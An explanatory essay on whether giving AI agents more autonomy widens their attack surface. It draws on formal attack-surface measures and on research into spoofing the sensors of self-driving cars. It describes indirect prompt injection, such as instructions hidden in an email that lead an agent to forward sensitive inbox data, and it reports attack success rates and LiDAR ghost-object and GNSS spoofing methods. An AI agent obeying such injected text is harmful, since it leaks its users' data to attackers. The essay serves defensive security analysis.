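# Does giving an AI agent more autonomy necessarily widen its attack surface?

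## What autonomy and attack surface mean

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal, in software or in a physical machine such as a car. To act, it needs information about the world, and other people can write, alter or fake some of it. Many security researchers therefore expect more autonomous agents to give outsiders more ways to steer them. Whether more autonomy must have this effect depends a good deal on what "autonomy" means.

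One email assistant drafts a reply to a message that its user has pasted in, and the user reads the draft, fixes it and sends it. Another watches the whole inbox, looks things up on the web and sends replies itself. A stranger who wants to misuse the first assistant has to get past its user twice, when the user decides what to paste and when the user reads the draft. The stranger can reach the second just by sending an email. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI models, describes such a case, in which an unknown sender hides instructions in an email to make the agent collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker.

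### How outside information steers an agent

In most software agents, a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to continue the text it receives, chooses the actions. It acts by writing tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that the surrounding software carries out, such as a request to fetch a web page or send an email. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a loop in which the agent plans, selects a tool, executes the call and updates its record of what has happened. The loop repeats until the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the tools into retrieval tools, which bring information in, and execution tools, which change something outside the agent.

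When a result comes back, it joins the same text that holds the user's request, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material it should only read. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in content the agent will read, so that the agent follows them instead of its user. The attacker needs no access to the agent, only to something it will retrieve, which is why Kim and colleagues call this kind of adversary the most constrained but also highly realistic.

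Physical machines are open to sensor spoofing, in which an attacker feeds a sensor a false signal so that the machine perceives something untrue, such as an obstacle on an empty road. The false signal changes what the machine perceives but not its goal, whereas an injected instruction is meant to change the goal. Software agents can take in false facts too. Kim and colleagues list "malicious data injection" separately from prompt injection, and in one of their examples an attacker supplies the value for a sensitive financial parameter, which an agent could use while doing exactly what its user asked.

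### Four changes that go by one name

Four things changed between the first email assistant and the second, and people call each of them "more autonomy".

The second assistant has more input channels, the routes by which outside information reaches an agent. Its owner could have added input channels without changing anything else. Suppose the drafting assistant is given web search so it can check train times before drafting. It still cannot send anything, and its user still reads every draft, but anyone who can publish a web page now has a chance of putting text in front of it.

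The assistant's powers, meaning the data it may reach and the actions it may take, have also grown. Only its powers would change if the drafting assistant could send mail and book meetings but still worked from pasted messages and asked its user to confirm each action. No new strangers could reach it, but a bad draft that the user approved without checking carefully would be sent immediately.

An agent can stop needing human approval while its inputs and powers stay the same. For example, it could read the same pasted message and have the same ability to send messages, but no longer need a person to confirm before it sends one.

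Run length is harder to isolate, since an agent that stops for confirmation at every step cannot work unattended for long. Without those stops, the same agent might handle one pasted message and finish, or work through four hundred overnight. In the longer run, the agent reads more text from strangers while nobody is watching. The Frontier Model Forum points out that if the agent also keeps a memory, one piece of corrupt information can continue to shape its actions long after the original source is gone.

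The four are not perfectly independent. Access to an inbox is both a power, because the inbox holds private data, and an input channel, because any stranger can write to it. Kim and colleagues use a finer list of seven design dimensions: trust in inputs, access to sensitive data, workflow, actions, memory, tools and user interface. They call the seven "conceptually orthogonal" but add that real implementations can make them depend on one another.

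Human approval is missing from that list, but another well-known scheme is based almost entirely on it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy by how far an agent's designers let it operate without user involvement. Their five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that designers can choose the level freely, they describe how a single agent would handle the same research request at each one, with its model, tools (web browsing, running code, writing documents) and computer all fixed. The user plans the work and calls on the agent for help at the lowest level and only watches at the highest, but what the agent can read and do stays the same.

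Feng and colleagues also compare two agents. One runs all day without supervision but can only call a calculator, while the other has many tools and keeps asking its user for feedback. The calculator agent is more autonomous by their definition, but an attacker could do very little with it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent typically worked for about 45 seconds between a human message and its next stop, and this barely changed. The longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any confirmation about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new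 users. At least some of them had stopped approving each step and were watching the agent instead, which is probably a weaker defense against an attack that finishes in seconds.

Anthropic also had Claude score nearly a million tool calls, made by other companies' software, for autonomy and risk on scales of 1 to 10. Monitoring email and alerting staff to urgent messages averaged 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records on request averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These scores are Claude's estimates, and "risk" covers any harm if something goes wrong, whether or not an attacker caused it. They are still decent evidence that autonomy and possible damage don't always rise together.

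### The levels of driving automation

Engineers were grading machine autonomy long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea machines. The best-known scale is for cars and runs from Level 0 to Level 5, as defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). NHTSA, the US road safety agency, explains it in plain language in *Levels of Automation*. At Levels 0 to 2, "you drive, you monitor", with varying amounts of help. At Level 3, the system drives, but you must be ready to take over when it asks. At Level 4, the system drives and you ride, but only within limited service areas. At Level 5, it drives on all roads and in all conditions.

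The steps therefore record a shift of work from human to machine, both in driving and in stepping in when the driving fails. That is close to the approval component in the email example, but it leaves out most of what the machine has to take in. SAE International calls the system's role "orthogonal" to the conditions under which it operates, and explains that it combined the two into one scale for simplicity. In its example, airport shuttles on enclosed courses have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, faces a much harder task.

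SAE makes that point about engineering difficulty, but a similar one should hold for security. People outside the fence have little chance to put anything in front of the shuttle's sensors, while on an open road anyone can. So a vehicle with a higher level of automation can have a smaller attack surface.

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because in robotics research it used to mean deciding independently and self-sufficiently. By that definition, a vehicle that depends on outside parties for important functions, such as collecting data, should count as "cooperative". More autonomy in this older sense means fewer links to the outside, which is nearly the opposite of what people mean when they call the second email assistant autonomous.

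### Attack surface and exposure

A system's attack surface consists of the parts through which an attacker can send data in or get data out. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it slightly more broadly in its glossary entry *attack surface*, as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker "can try" to get in, affect the system or take data out. A point therefore belongs to the surface even if every attempt there fails. Researchers have turned the idea into a formal measure, but the informal definition is enough to distinguish attack surface from exposure.

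Exposure is the harm an attacker can expect to cause through the attack surface, given the defences in place. NIST's glossary entry *Exposure* includes a similar definition, the combination of likelihood and impact for a risk.

An agent's attack surface can grow while its exposure, the damage an attacker can expect to do, falls. In an example with invented numbers, an email assistant reads only mail, one attempted attack in ten succeeds, and a success costs the owner £1,000 because the assistant can forward anything to anyone. An attacker who tries once can expect to do £100 of damage. If the assistant can also read web pages and shared documents, with the same odds on each channel, but can write only to people already in the owner's address book, a success might cost £50. An attacker who tries all three channels can then expect to do £15 of damage. Without the address-book limit, that would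 be £300, three times the original figure.

The four components of autonomy affect the attack surface differently. New input channels widen it directly. New powers widen it when they give data another way out or let the agent affect something it could not reach before. Removing the confirmation step or leaving the agent to run overnight adds no new point of entry, but these changes make attacks through existing points more likely to succeed or give attackers more attempts. An agent can therefore become considerably more dangerous to own without its attack surface widening, if the definition is taken literally. People who say that autonomy "widens the attack surface" often mean that it increases exposure, or that it does both.

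### Two positions

On one view, every capability added to an agent gives attackers another way in. "Every tool an agent can access expands both its capability and its exposure," the Frontier Model Forum writes. It reasons that tools return content directly into the text the model works from, so a compromised tool can both run malicious code and deliver a prompt injection. Dehghantanha and Homayoun hold that combining language models with tools, outside knowledge and autonomous loops "vastly enlarges the attack surface". They map the entry points stage by stage, from prompts and retrieved documents through tools, cloud accounts and memory to other agents and the software supply chain. They also cite a study that found 19 remote code execution flaws across 11 agent frameworks. The Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand state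 in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that every individual component of an agentic AI system widens its attack surface.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) claims that the attack surface grows with the product of the additions to an agent rather than their sum. The argument is that tools can be dangerous in combination. A tool that reads files is harmless by itself, and so is one that sends email, but together they can send a file to a stranger. Five tools make ten possible pairs and ten tools make forty-five, so the number of combinations grows faster than the number of tools. How many of those pairs an attacker could actually use depends on the particular tools.

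The other view is that whether a way in leads to harm depends on the system's design. Much of the support for it comes from the same organisations. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the same injection may do little in an agent tightly sandboxed from other systems, but may leak data or alter systems if the agent can reach the whole filesystem and stored passwords. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that the privileges an organisation assigns to an agent "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. In their hypothetical example, a procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool in its workflow inherits all the agent's privileges and can then change contracts and approve payments. The compromise is serious because the organisation granted the agent so much access and never reviewed it.

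Someone who holds the first view can accept all of this and answer that limits sometimes fail. Dehghantanha and Homayoun found that input filters and similar guardrails stop superficial attacks but can be bypassed, and that stronger measures, such as isolating the agent or having a person confirm its actions, reduce the risk without guaranteeing safety. If every defence fails some of the time, each new channel adds some exposure unless the owner removes some elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that such restrictions also make an agent less useful. For example, an assistant that can write only to known contacts cannot answer a new customer. The remaining disagreement is about whether an owner can limit the harm as the agent reads and does more, and still have an agent worth using.

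## How an attack surface is measured

People on both sides of this disagreement compare agents, so they need a way to tell which is more open to attack. Software engineers have worked on that problem since the early 2000s, and one group proved that a program with a larger attack surface is open to more attacks. The proof does not directly answer whether an agent that takes in more must be more exposed, because it depends on a condition that often fails in practice and the group used "attack" in a very broad sense.

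### Counting ways into Windows

Theisen, Munaiah and colleagues (2018) reviewed uses of the phrase "attack surface" in *Attack Surface Definitions* and found a 1972 patent in which it meant the cutting tip of a drill. Michael Howard of Microsoft brought the phrase into software security in a 2003 magazine article. That year, Howard, Pincus and Wing developed the idea into a general way of comparing versions of a system in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, using Windows as their example.

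Howard and colleagues counted opportunities for attack, meaning features that attackers tend to use, whether or not anyone has found a bug in them. They objected to the usual measures at the time, which were the number of bugs in a program's code and the number of public security advisories that mentioned it. A bug count misses undiscovered bugs and gives a trivial bug the same weight as a disastrous one, and an advisory count doesn't reflect how the owner has set up a particular machine.

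"Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces" listed 20 Windows features that attackers could use and gave each a weight. An open network socket, where a program listens for connections, counted 1.0. A background service counted 0.4, plus 0.8 if it ran by default and another 0.9 if it ran with administrator rights. A machine's score was the sum of the weights for everything on it. Windows NT 4.0 with its web server scored 598.3 as installed. Following a security checklist to switch off services, remove unneeded accounts and tighten permissions lowered the score to 395.4. Windows 2000 went from 342.2 to 305.1. Machines locked down in this way escaped the Code Red worm. Many owners of infected machines didn't know they were running a web server, because Windows 2000 switched it on by default.

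The paper warns against reading too much into the total. Two systems can get the same score but be open to quite different attacks, for example if one has ten features of one kind and none of another, and the second system has the reverse. The paper also calls it a big mistake to compare a score for Windows with one for Linux, because the relevant features and the likely threats both differ.

### Entry points, channels and data

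Howard's method needed someone who knew Windows well enough to choose the features and weights. When Manadhata and Wing tried it on Linux, they found no basis for choosing weights, so they weighted every feature equally. Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007), in *A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface*, therefore looked for a definition that would work for any program. They modelled a program as a machine that moves from state to state by performing actions. Some actions take in data from the surroundings, some send data out, and the rest are internal. The surroundings contain an attacker, other systems and a shared store of data.

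In this model, a system's attack surface is a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩:

- M is the set of entry points and exit points, the pieces of code ("methods") that receive data from outside or send it out. They can be indirect. If a login page hands a password to an authentication routine, both are entry points.
- C is the set of channels, the connections through which outsiders reach those methods, such as network sockets.
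- I is the set of untrusted data items, such as files, cookies and database records, which persist between runs and which the system shares with the attacker.

For the email assistant, M would include the code that fetches a web page and the code that sends a message. C would include its network connections, and I would include stored emails and calendar entries. (A "channel" here is narrower than an agent's input channel.)

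System A has a larger attack surface than system B if A's three sets contain everything in B's (M_A ⊇ M_B, C_A ⊇ C_B and I_A ⊇ I_B) and at least one of them contains something more. For many pairs of systems, neither has a larger attack surface than the other by this definition. An assistant that reads fifty websites does not have a larger attack surface than one that reads only a calendar, because the first assistant does not read the calendar.

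### More potential attacks, everything else being equal

Theorem 1 of the 2007 paper states that if system A has a larger attack surface than system B then, "everything else being equal", every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A, and A has at least one more.

To prove this, suppose A has one extra method, m, and is otherwise identical to B. A can do whatever B can do in the corresponding state, so every sequence of actions possible with B is also possible with A. Because m is an entry or exit point, at least one sequence possible with A includes m, and that sequence cannot happen with B, which lacks m. An extra channel leads to the same result, because every channel in the model serves at least one method that could not run without it. The argument for an extra data item is similar.

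The condition matters in the first half of the argument. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) later worded it as "the rest of the resources of A and B being equal". In the earlier example, the email assistant gains new inputs but can then write only to people in its owner's address book. Its attack surface has grown, and the new inputs make new sequences possible. But it can no longer read an email and then write to a stranger, as the old assistant could. Neither set of attacks contains the other, and the theorem does not apply. Owners who give an agent more to read often change its limits at the same time.

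Howard and colleagues had defined an attack as a sequence of actions that exploits a vulnerability and reaches the attacker's goal. Manadhata and colleagues dropped both requirements and counted any sequence of actions in which the system takes in or sends out data as a potential attack. Under their definition, a colleague's lunch invitation arriving in the assistant's calendar is a potential attack, so the extra attacks that the theorem guarantees may all be harmless. Manadhata and Wing also leave the attacker's skill and resources out of the model, so an amateur and a government agency face the same attack surface.

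This supports the claim by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners that every component widens an agent's attack surface, at least for components that outside data can reach. It doesn't show how much less secure the agent becomes.

### Damage divided by effort

Manadhata and colleagues therefore added a second measure. Each resource on the attack surface gets a damage potential (the harm an attacker can do by using it) and an effort (the work of gaining the access rights needed to use it). Its contribution is its damage potential divided by its effort. In a C program, for example, a method that runs with full administrator privileges has high damage potential, and a method that anyone can call without logging in takes little effort. The whole system's measurement is three sums of these contributions, one each for methods, channels and data items.

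Theorem 2 covers two systems, A and B, with the same triple. If an attacker can do more damage through some resource in A than through its counterpart in B, or can use it with less effort, then attacks(A) ⊇ attacks(B), meaning that every attack on B also works on A. This relation is weaker than the one in Theorem 1 because the two sets of attacks can be identical.

The paper reports scores for two programs that serve files over a network, ⟨312.99, 1.00, 18.90⟩ for ProFTPD and ⟨392.33, 1.00, 17.60⟩ for Wu-FTPD. Neither program scores lower on all three measures. The paper favors ProFTPD if the main concern is an attacker gaining higher privileges on the machine, and Wu-FTPD if it is the safety of the stored files. Of the two mail servers measured, Courier scored higher for methods and data, and Cyrus scored higher for channels.

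Access rights can change a score a great deal. Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing, in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Enterprise Software*, applied this measurement to a service from SAP, a maker of business software. In one example, a method with a damage potential of 73 contributes 73 to the score if it is public (effort 1) and about 4 if only internal components can call it (effort 18). They also compared three successive versions of the service. Before the third version, SAP's developers made one public interface internal, which alone would have lowered the score. But they also added features that outweighed this reduction, and the score rose from 4,687 to about 5,298.

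Manadhata and colleagues also wanted a third quantity, the probability that a given method has an exploitable flaw, because risk analysts usually multiply the consequence of an event by its probability and add up the results. Nobody could estimate this probability reliably, so they set it to 1 for every method, on the grounds that a method with no known flaw may turn out to have one later.

They also noted that their measure can rank two systems in what seems to be the wrong order. If one system has 1,000 entry points with a ratio of 1 each, and another has a single entry point with a ratio of 999, the first has the larger attack surface, 1,000 to 999, yet seems more secure. They explained that sums handle extreme events badly, which risk analysts already knew, and they expected no such cases because they would compare only similar systems, with comparable resources and ratios. That assumption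 is reasonable for two file servers but less so for agents, because a buyer could easily be choosing between an office assistant that reads a thousand sources and only displays summaries and one that reads a single inbox and pays invoices.

The evidence for the measure is decent but indirect. Most of the 20 system administrators surveyed agreed with the overall approach, and in 110 Microsoft security bulletins the measure's indicators of damage and effort tracked the severity of real flaws. In 2007 the researchers had not yet checked any total against actual attacks. By 2011 Manadhata and Wing had reported that most of the security patches they examined in open-source programs such as Firefox lowered the measurement, as they should if the measure is sound.

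### The email assistant worked through

The two measures can give different results for the same change. In an example with invented numbers, an assistant reads calendar invitations, web pages or both, and an attacker wants it to send a harmful email. Effort is 2 for calendar invitations, because the attacker needs the user's address, and 1 for web pages, which anyone can publish. Damage is 4 if the assistant needs its user's approval to send email, 8 if it doesn't, and 1 if outside content cannot influence any action and can at most mislead a reader.

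| Version of the assistant | Calendar | Web | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar only, with approval | 4/2 = 2 | none | 2 |
| Calendar only, without approval | 8/2 = 4 | none | 4 |
| Calendar and web, without approval | 8/2 = 4 | 8/1 = 8 | 12 |
| Calendar and web, without approval, content barred from influencing actions | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/1 = 1 | 1.5 |

Removing approval doubles the calendar's contribution without adding an entry point. By the formal definition, it could even shrink the attack surface, because the code that receives the user's click on "approve" is itself an entry point. The last of the four versions has the lowest total, even though it has more inputs than the first and no human approval.

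Published work often leaves the meaning of "attack surface" unclear. Of the 644 works that Theisen and colleagues reviewed, 71% used the phrase without defining it or citing a definition, and the rest contained six different kinds of definition.

The low total in the last row depends on how much damage remains once the defence is in place. If that damage is d for each input, the total is d/2 + d, or 1.5d. The supervised, calendar-only assistant has a total of 2, so the assistant that reads more and asks nobody has a lower total only if d is less than about 1.33. To achieve that, the defence has to remove more than five-sixths of the original damage of 8.

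Some experts would not give any defence that much credit. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, has a draft system called AIVSS for scoring flaws in agents. It starts from a flaw's severity on a standard 10-point scale and adds part of the gap between that figure and 10. The size of that part depends mainly on ten features of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. One of them is whether the agent can act without human approval. Suppose a flaw has a severity of 6.0 and the agent's other nine features add up to 4. At the default settings, the flaw scores 7.6 if a human approves every action and 7.9 if nobody does. The direction agrees with the table above, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Both scores fall in the band that OWASP labels "High", and OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equivalent.

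OWASP multiplies the score by 0.67 for strong, tested defences, reasoning that no defence can fully remove the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. With the same multiplier, the email assistant's total would fall from 12 to about 8, still twice the figure for the unsupervised calendar-only version, instead of to 1.5. This is only a rough illustration, since OWASP's scores rank severity and cannot be added or averaged. OWASP also calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to revise it as organisations report how well their defences work. The 1 in the table is a guess too, and only tests of actual defences can show which guess is closer.

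### From file servers to agents that read

Manadhata and Wing's measure compares similar systems, and they left other uses to future work. The definition of the attack surface applies fairly easily to agents, because an agent also has code that takes data in, code that sends data out, and files that outsiders can write to. The numbers assigned to those parts are harder to apply to agents.

In the 2003 paper by Howard and colleagues, an email can be a "carrier" for an attacker's program, and a typical worm or virus succeeds when software on the victim's machine extracts the program and runs it. Turning off macros, for instance, can make such an email harmless by removing one of the things that could run the program. This defence is harder to apply to an agent because its language model can treat an ordinary sentence as an instruction. Nobody can turn that ability off without disabling the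 agent, which needs it to follow its user's instructions. An attack through a web page may therefore work even if the code that fetches the page has no flaws.

Damage also becomes harder to assign to a particular entry point. On a file server, an attacker who takes over a method gains that method's privileges. An agent's web-fetching code may have almost no privileges, but the text it returns can lead the model to use any tool the agent has. That is why each unsupervised input in the table has the damage value of sending mail. If the owner also let the assistant make payments, and this doubled the damage value to 16, the contributions of the calendar and the web would both double, raising the total from 12 to 24 with no new input. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty as information crossing an agent's layers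 in "semantically opaque ways", which allows attacks that monitoring a single layer cannot detect.

The measure also can't account for inputs that make other inputs safer, because it is a sum of positive numbers and a new input can never lower it. For example, a web page might help the assistant notice that an invoice in its inbox is fake.

Setting every probability to 1 made sense when nobody could estimate the chance of a flaw, but with agents, researchers can run attacks and count how many work. *RATION* (2026), which proposes a way to control agents' access according to risk, includes results for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with no added defence. Attacks succeeded 69.7% of the time in coding tasks, 32.8% in finance and 1.9% in tasks on a Windows computer. Each area has its own tasks, which may explain some of this spread. But if the rates are roughly right, treating every attack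 as certain to succeed overstates the danger by a factor of about 1.4 in coding and more than 50 on Windows, which could easily cause two agents to be ranked in the wrong order.

Newer measures start from how agents behave under attack. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) covers 14 attack techniques against agents that analyse data, and measures success rate and severity separately. For attacks that hijack an agent, severity is the furthest any unauthorised effect spreads, on a five-level scale. Separating success rate from severity is close to the split between probability and consequence that Manadhata and colleagues wanted.

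Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar success measure, the Unsafe Action Rate, the share of test scenarios in which an agent takes an action that breaks its policy. They also define a Privilege-Escalation Distance, the smallest number of steps from any untrusted input to any privileged action. If a confirmation counts as a step, removing it shortens every route that passed through it. A new input changes the distance only if it opens a route shorter than the existing ones, so adding many harmless inputs far from any privileged action would not affect it. By default each step counts the same, so a confirmation that users click through without reading adds as much distance as a careful review.

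Measures of behaviour cover only the attacks that somebody thought to test. An agent could have an Unsafe Action Rate of zero and then fail the first time an attacker tries a new attack. The 2007 definition doesn't have this weakness, because it includes every way into a system, even those that nobody has exploited yet.

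## False sensor signals on vehicles

By the 2007 definition, every sensor on a self-driving car is part of its attack surface, because anyone at the roadside can put something in front of it. The car cannot drive without these sensors, and researchers have spent about a decade fooling them, so vehicles are a good place to check how often an exposed input leads to harm. Whether harm follows depends largely on what the car's software does with a false reading before it affects the brakes.

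### What each sensor adds

Cameras record colour and fine detail, so software can use them to read signs, lane markings and traffic lights. They are also cheap. But they work poorly in low light, and they produce a flat image, so the software has to estimate distance.

LiDAR measures distance directly by sending out infrared laser pulses and timing their return. Each pulse travels to an object and back at the speed of light, c, so if it returns after a time Δt, the object is at a distance of d = c × Δt / 2. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 metres away. Repeating this in all directions gives a "point cloud", a three-dimensional picture made of dots. Fog, heavy rain and snow degrade the picture. Radar does much the same with radio waves. It keeps working in fog and rain and also measures how fast an object is approaching, but its picture is much coarser.

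Satellite positioning, such as GPS, gives the car's position. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation. The software can use these measurements to work out how far the car has moved since its last known position, for example in a tunnel. Small errors add up, so this only works for a while.

Researchers have published ways to falsify all five. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues survey attacks in which a camera-based detector misses a stop sign, a LiDAR picks up a car that isn't there, or a forged satellite signal shifts a vehicle's estimated position. They write that relying on so many kinds of sensor "greatly expands the attack surface", but they also list combining sensors among the main defences. Whether the extra sensors lower a vehicle's overall exposure is an empirical question.

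### From a reading to the brakes

Self-driving cars, ground robots and drones mostly process sensor readings in the same order. Suppose a van has stopped ahead of a self-driving car. Perception turns the raw data into a list of objects, including a van at 40 metres. Localization estimates the car's position, often to within centimetres, by combining satellite, inertial and LiDAR data with a detailed map. Tracking links the van in one frame (one sensor snapshot) to the van in the next, so the software treats it as one object. Prediction estimates where the van will be over the next few seconds. Planning then chooses whether to brake or change lanes, and control turns that choice into brake pressure and steering.

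Each stage relies on the previous one being right, as Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on perception. An early error can therefore reach the brakes, though it can also die out on the way. "Component-level success does not guarantee system-level harm," write Zhang, Luo and colleagues, whose survey is largely an attempt to find where attacks fail.

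The survey covers 121 papers on attacks and defences, selected from work published in the main security, software, AI and robotics venues from 2015 to 2025. It represents each attack as a graph that starts with a physical signal or object, passes through software errors and may end in a physical consequence such as a collision. Each arrow has a condition, such as the car having no map data that would reveal a missed sign. Two experts drew each graph separately and then settled their differences.

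They describe each error by several attributes, three of which do most of the work:

- Precision is how accurately the attacker can produce the error they want. It is low if the error is uncontrolled and high if the attacker can place it reliably.
- Continuity is how steadily the error lasts. It is low for an error in a single frame, medium if the error covers several frames with gaps, and high if it appears in every frame.
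- Closeness is how near the false object, or the spot where a real one has vanished, is to the vehicle. Only a close error triggers an immediate response.

The graph explained in most detail is for a false LiDAR object. An attacker sends false laser signals so that the LiDAR reports a nonexistent vehicle ahead, and the car may or may not brake for it.

Against modern sensors and robust detectors, it is difficult to create a ghost vehicle within five metres of the car, because a real vehicle at that range fills the scan with dense points that are hard to imitate. Zhang, Luo and colleagues judge that placing the ghost directly in front of the car, the obvious way to cause hard braking, is correct in principle but not always practical.

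They consider it more feasible to make the ghost appear further away, at medium range, and seem to move. If it lasts for enough frames, the tracking stage treats it as a moving vehicle. The prediction stage then extends its motion into the car's path, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted imminent collision. The attacker therefore does not have to create a false object close to the car.

On either route, a camera covering the same stretch of road shows no vehicle there. The false vehicle is accepted only if the LiDAR data outweighs the camera data when the two are combined, so the graph includes that as a condition.

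### Stages that filter and stages that amplify

Tracking can filter out a false object or amplify it. A tracker will generally ignore an object that appears for one frame and vanishes, because detectors often make such mistakes. Suppose an attack fools 90% of frames, the survey's threshold for high continuity, and the attacker needs six in a row. If the frames were independent, the chance of success would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. They are not really independent, because whatever spoils one frame often spoils the next. In an earlier study of prediction errors, Zhang and other colleagues found that six frames were substantially harder to corrupt than one.

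Once the tracker has accepted a false object, though, it keeps the track alive through a few missing frames, because real vehicles can disappear briefly behind other things. In the survey's terms, tracking can raise an error's continuity from medium to high. The same feature makes it harder to hide a real vehicle from a tracker than from a single-frame detector, because a brief disappearance isn't enough.

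Prediction amplifies errors by extending them into the future, but driving software may not predict every object's path. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, first smooths each object's path and may skip prediction for objects that are moving too slowly. One published attack relies on small errors in a parked car's detected position growing into a large prediction error. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that Apollo would make no prediction for that car. Researchers have also attacked a neural predictor that Apollo uses only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings. Researchers who combine a detector, a tracker and a predictor of their own leave out such details, so the attack success rates they report may be too high.

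The car's planning software filters out errors that don't affect what the car is about to do. A falsely detected vehicle in the car's lane matters on any road, but a missed stop sign matters only at a junction, and perhaps not even there if the map already records the sign. The effect of attacks that slow the detector depends on the vehicles' relative speed. These last two kinds of error are indirect, so the attacker has to create the right traffic situation or wait for it.

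### What researchers have tested

Only 4 of the survey's 59 attacks on object detection or localization had been tested against sensor fusion, which combines several sensors' readings into one estimate. Fusion is standard on the vehicles these attacks target, so the literature probably overstates how easy they are to fool, since an object missing from the LiDAR data may still show up on camera. The lack of testing also means there is little evidence of how well fusion withstands deliberate attacks.

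Khan and colleagues found the same gap in their own set of 48 studies. Forty-one tampered with a sensor's input, and only six attacked fusion, the stage where the software combines data from the sensors. Sixteen recommended fusion as a defence but gave no evidence that it would stop the attack they described. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), a survey of practitioners and researchers, 85% of respondents used fusion and anomaly detection against jamming and spoofing, while only 27% of participants reported testing sensors.

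According to *ATLAS* (2026), which introduces a test set for LiDAR attacks, standard robustness tests mainly cover bad weather, sensor noise and missing beams rather than deliberate attacks. Attack researchers have also focused on early detectors that examine one frame at a time. They have largely not tested newer designs, including those that use several frames, so it is unknown whether these would resist attacks better.

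Many attacks also assume knowledge that a stranger by the road is unlikely to have. LiDAR and radar studies often assume the attacker has full knowledge of the victim's software, and one attack using false satellite signals is tuned with the victim's own LiDAR image. Altering a camera's view, however, often requires no inside knowledge. Weather, lighting and sensor noise further reduce the precision of attacks.

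The survey leaves out newer designs in which one large neural network does most of the driving, so its account of filters and amplifiers may not apply to them. Its graphs record expert judgement about what should happen rather than measurements of each arrow. Fifteen specialists reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well, and at least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on each of six points. Only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represented uncertainty.

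### How fusion and other defences work

Software can combine sensor data before or after it detects objects. Early fusion merges the raw data first, for example by projecting the LiDAR's points onto the camera image. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software matches their results, for example by accepting a vehicle if the camera's box and the LiDAR's box overlap enough. Early fusion can use faint evidence that neither sensor would report alone, but it needs more computing power and careful alignment. Late fusion is easier to build and change, but an attacker who can fool each detector separately can get past it.

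For position, the software usually takes a weighted average, in which more reliable readings get more weight. With two independent estimates, x₁ and x₂, whose typical errors are σ₁ and σ₂, the combined estimate is:

(x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

To take invented numbers, suppose matching the LiDAR scan to a map is accurate to 0.1 metres and satellite positioning to 1 metre. The satellite reading then gets about 1% of the weight. A forged position 10 metres off moves the estimate by only 10 centimetres, too little to push a car out of its lane. In practice the software uses a Kalman filter, which repeats this averaging as the car moves and also uses the car's last position and speed. Many such systems throw out readings that jump too far.

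Consistency checks test whether sensor readings are physically possible. For example, a solid vehicle blocks the laser from reaching whatever is behind it, but a ghost vehicle created by false signals may not. A real car also doesn't jump sideways between frames. These checks work best outdoors, where there are many surrounding features to compare.

Gradual attacks are harder to catch because each reading looks plausible on its own. In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) compared the movement implied by satellite positions with the movement measured on board and tracked how the gap changed over time. On two of the three subsets of a real-world dataset, their detector beat the other time-based models tested, with F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.98. An F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of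 attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

These are good scores, but they could still mean a lot of false alarms on the road. Suppose half of a test set is spoofed. A detector that catches 95% of the spoofed samples and is right in 95% of its alarms also raises an alarm on 5% of the genuine samples. On a road where one sample in 10,000 is spoofed, it would raise about 500 false alarms for each correct one. A car could not brake for all of them. Its designers would have to set a higher threshold, which would let more attacks through, or have the car respond with something milder than braking.

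Manufacturers can also harden the sensor itself. Some recent LiDARs randomise the timing of their pulses, which defeats attacks that need to predict it. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, in which the sensor gives its pulses a recognisable pattern and rejects light that lacks it. Manufacturers introduced fingerprinting to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other, but it also turned out to be a strong defence against spoofing.

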